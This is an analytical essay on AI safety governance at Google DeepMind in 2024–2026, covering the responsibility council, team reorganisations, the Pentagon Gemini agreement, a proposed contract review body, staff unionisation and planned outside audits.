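Hassabis later defended his decision to build trust with Google's leaders and keep a seat "at the table", where he could help decide safety questions. He told his biographer that he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anyone's good intentions. Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* quotes these remarks. According to Turner, he also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch".

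Hassabis was describing his own position, but the council depends on trust in much the same way. Its influence comes from its members' seniority rather than from any published rule requiring the company to follow its advice.

### Reporting lines from 2024 to August 2026

At the merger in 2023, Pichai left Google's responsible AI researchers in Google Research. In his April 2024 note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, he announced that they would move to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", and that Google would concentrate its model building there. He expected the changes to make responsibility clearer and help people working on models and products exchange information.

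The move probably gave these researchers better access to the models, but it also made them formally less independent by putting them under the same management as the people building those models.

Pichai wrote that several other responsibility teams had recently joined Trust and Safety, the central group that fights abuse of Google's services. One of them was probably Responsible Innovation, a team of about 30 that had checked projects against the AI Principles. A company spokesperson said that 90% of the team's staff went to Trust and Safety, according to the news report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Trust and Safety was already part of global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, so Google had put responsibility staff in that division well before 2026.

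Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis in August 2026 and reports to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that his job covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools.

Three DeepMind engineers saw the change as a loss of independence, Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* describes some employees pointing out that Hassabis had been a chief executive, while his successor was only a senior vice president. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that others worried about the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent. A Google spokesperson disputed this view and told Nolan that the laboratory would keep separate leadership and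 control over its research.

The new title alone proves little, because Google had owned DeepMind for twelve years and Hassabis had already lost the argument over legal separation. Kavukcuoglu also knows the review process, since his name came first in the byline of the 2022 post that described the Institutional Review Committee.

The pressure to release models is a more direct concern. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August, according to Nolan, and Pichai told staff in his August message that "we have to accelerate all this work". If the council advised another delay, Kavukcuoglu would have to weigh that advice against a schedule he answers to Pichai for. Hassabis faced the same conflict, but as a founder and Nobel laureate he probably had more freedom to disappoint Pichai.

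### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Later in August, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported that Google would move the 90-person AI responsibility team to global affairs. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganisation.

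This team's staff test models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and study how chatbots affect people psychologically. King probably led the team, which is distinct from the council.

Some staff feared that the move would make their research less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, so that they might not know which research questions to ask. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the laboratory, but the company refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

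Google's argument has some merit. Companies often keep internal auditors outside the departments they audit, so that an auditor's manager has no stake in the result. After the move, staff who find a dangerous capability in Gemini no longer work for the executive who has to release the model.

But global affairs has its own stake in the findings, because its staff argue Google's case to governments, and evidence that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon would make that work harder. The team would also lose everyday contact with the developers. Pichai moved responsible AI researchers into the laboratory in 2024 to give them that contact, and Google has not explained why it mattered less two years later.

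Neither Blueprint for Free Speech nor the Google statement it quotes mentions the council. The effect on the council depends largely on whether the 90 people include the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which writes the Ethics and Safety Assessments. If they do, the council now relies on assessments by staff in another division, who may find it harder to get information from developers. If they do not, the council could keep its main source of evidence but would still need the moved team's test results.

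### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. About 600 employees had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals, according to Nolan, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

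The agreement includes language on how the military should not use the models, but Turner writes that it is not binding. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words", as Nolan reported. In June 2026 he used the episode to criticize more broadly how Google governs AI, arguing in his essay "Trust is not Governance" that trust in a company's leaders cannot replace formal oversight.

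Kirsch's criticism applies to the council as well as to Hassabis. Staff may have good reason to trust its members, but even a trustworthy member can leave, change their mind or lose an argument with a more powerful colleague, and without formal rules the protection they provided is then lost. A supporter of Hassabis's approach could answer that rules also fail if nobody in power wants to apply them, and that a respected insider may achieve more in private than a board could by objecting in public.

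Turner thinks the agreement counts against that answer. He argues that if Hassabis's presence gave him much influence, Hassabis should have won at least one binding restriction. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because outsiders cannot know what terms Google would have accepted without him. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse.

Turner had also proposed a formal alternative. In March he wrote a 25-page plan for a seven-member Review Body to advise on contracts. Two seats would go to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services, and members would step aside when their own deals came up. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days. Compared with the council, it would have had clearer rules on most of the four tests:

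| Test | Responsibility and Safety Council | Turner's proposed Review Body |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the reviewers? | Not stated in the 2023 letter or on the web page | Google's chief scientist |
| Whom do they report to? | Not stated in the same two sources | The chief scientist and Google's chief executive |
| What can they see? | Risk assessments and test results | Contracts, with audits designed to respect military secrecy |
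| Who can check the decisions? | No published reviews | All AI staff, through a yearly report on any advice that management overrode |

Even this plan would have kept the reviewers' advice inside Google. Its main advantage was that staff would have found out if managers ignored the advice.

Turner sent the plan to Hassabis on 1 April, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. Google signed before he got an answer. Turner concedes that there may have been a legitimate reason for the delay, and that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms anyway.

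Turner's long account of these months never names the council. This is weak evidence that the council had no visible part in the decision, since an employee looking for someone to examine a military contract might have turned to it. But Turner was not in the negotiations, and the council could have reviewed the agreement confidentially. The contract may also have been outside the council's remit, which covers Google DeepMind's projects and collaborations. A sale of computing services to the Pentagon could count as Google Cloud's business, even though Google DeepMind built the model.

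Google publicly called the agreement "a responsible approach to supporting national security", according to *Google Signed a Pentagon AI Deal*, a post on Winsome Marketing's blog, but that does not settle the matter. Hassabis told DeepMind staff that the AI Principles had not changed and asked them to trust the company's review process, according to Turner. His claim about the principles is hard to accept because Google had removed its bans on weapons and unlawful surveillance in February 2025.

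The test that replaced those bans, whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, is hard to apply to a classified contract. Reviewers need to know what the customer will do with the model, but the agreement allows any lawful use. Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated servers that send nothing back to Google. If he is right, even a council with full access to the laboratory's work could not check how the military was using the model.

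Some evidence suggests that internal review can stop military work. Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, and he credits the company for it. He does not identify the reviewers, so the case shows that someone at Google can block a project but not that the council can.

Staff have meanwhile sought influence through unions. On 5 May, UK employees asked the laboratory to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite, aiming to end military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to Nolan.

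### Outside audits

People outside the company can test Gemini and criticise Google's published policies, as the GovAI researcher did with the Frontier Safety Framework. Doing so doesn't show them what the council advised about a particular model or whether anyone followed the advice.

An outside auditor might be able to determine how independent the council is. According to Reuters, the White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Google and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies also agreed to form internal safety teams, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

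The commitments are voluntary, and how well they check the council will depend on what Google lets the auditors see. Auditors with access to the council's records could compare its advice with the releases that followed and ask about any differences. They could also find out who appoints the members and whether members recuse themselves from reviews of their own work. If they see only written policies, they will learn little more than the public already knows.
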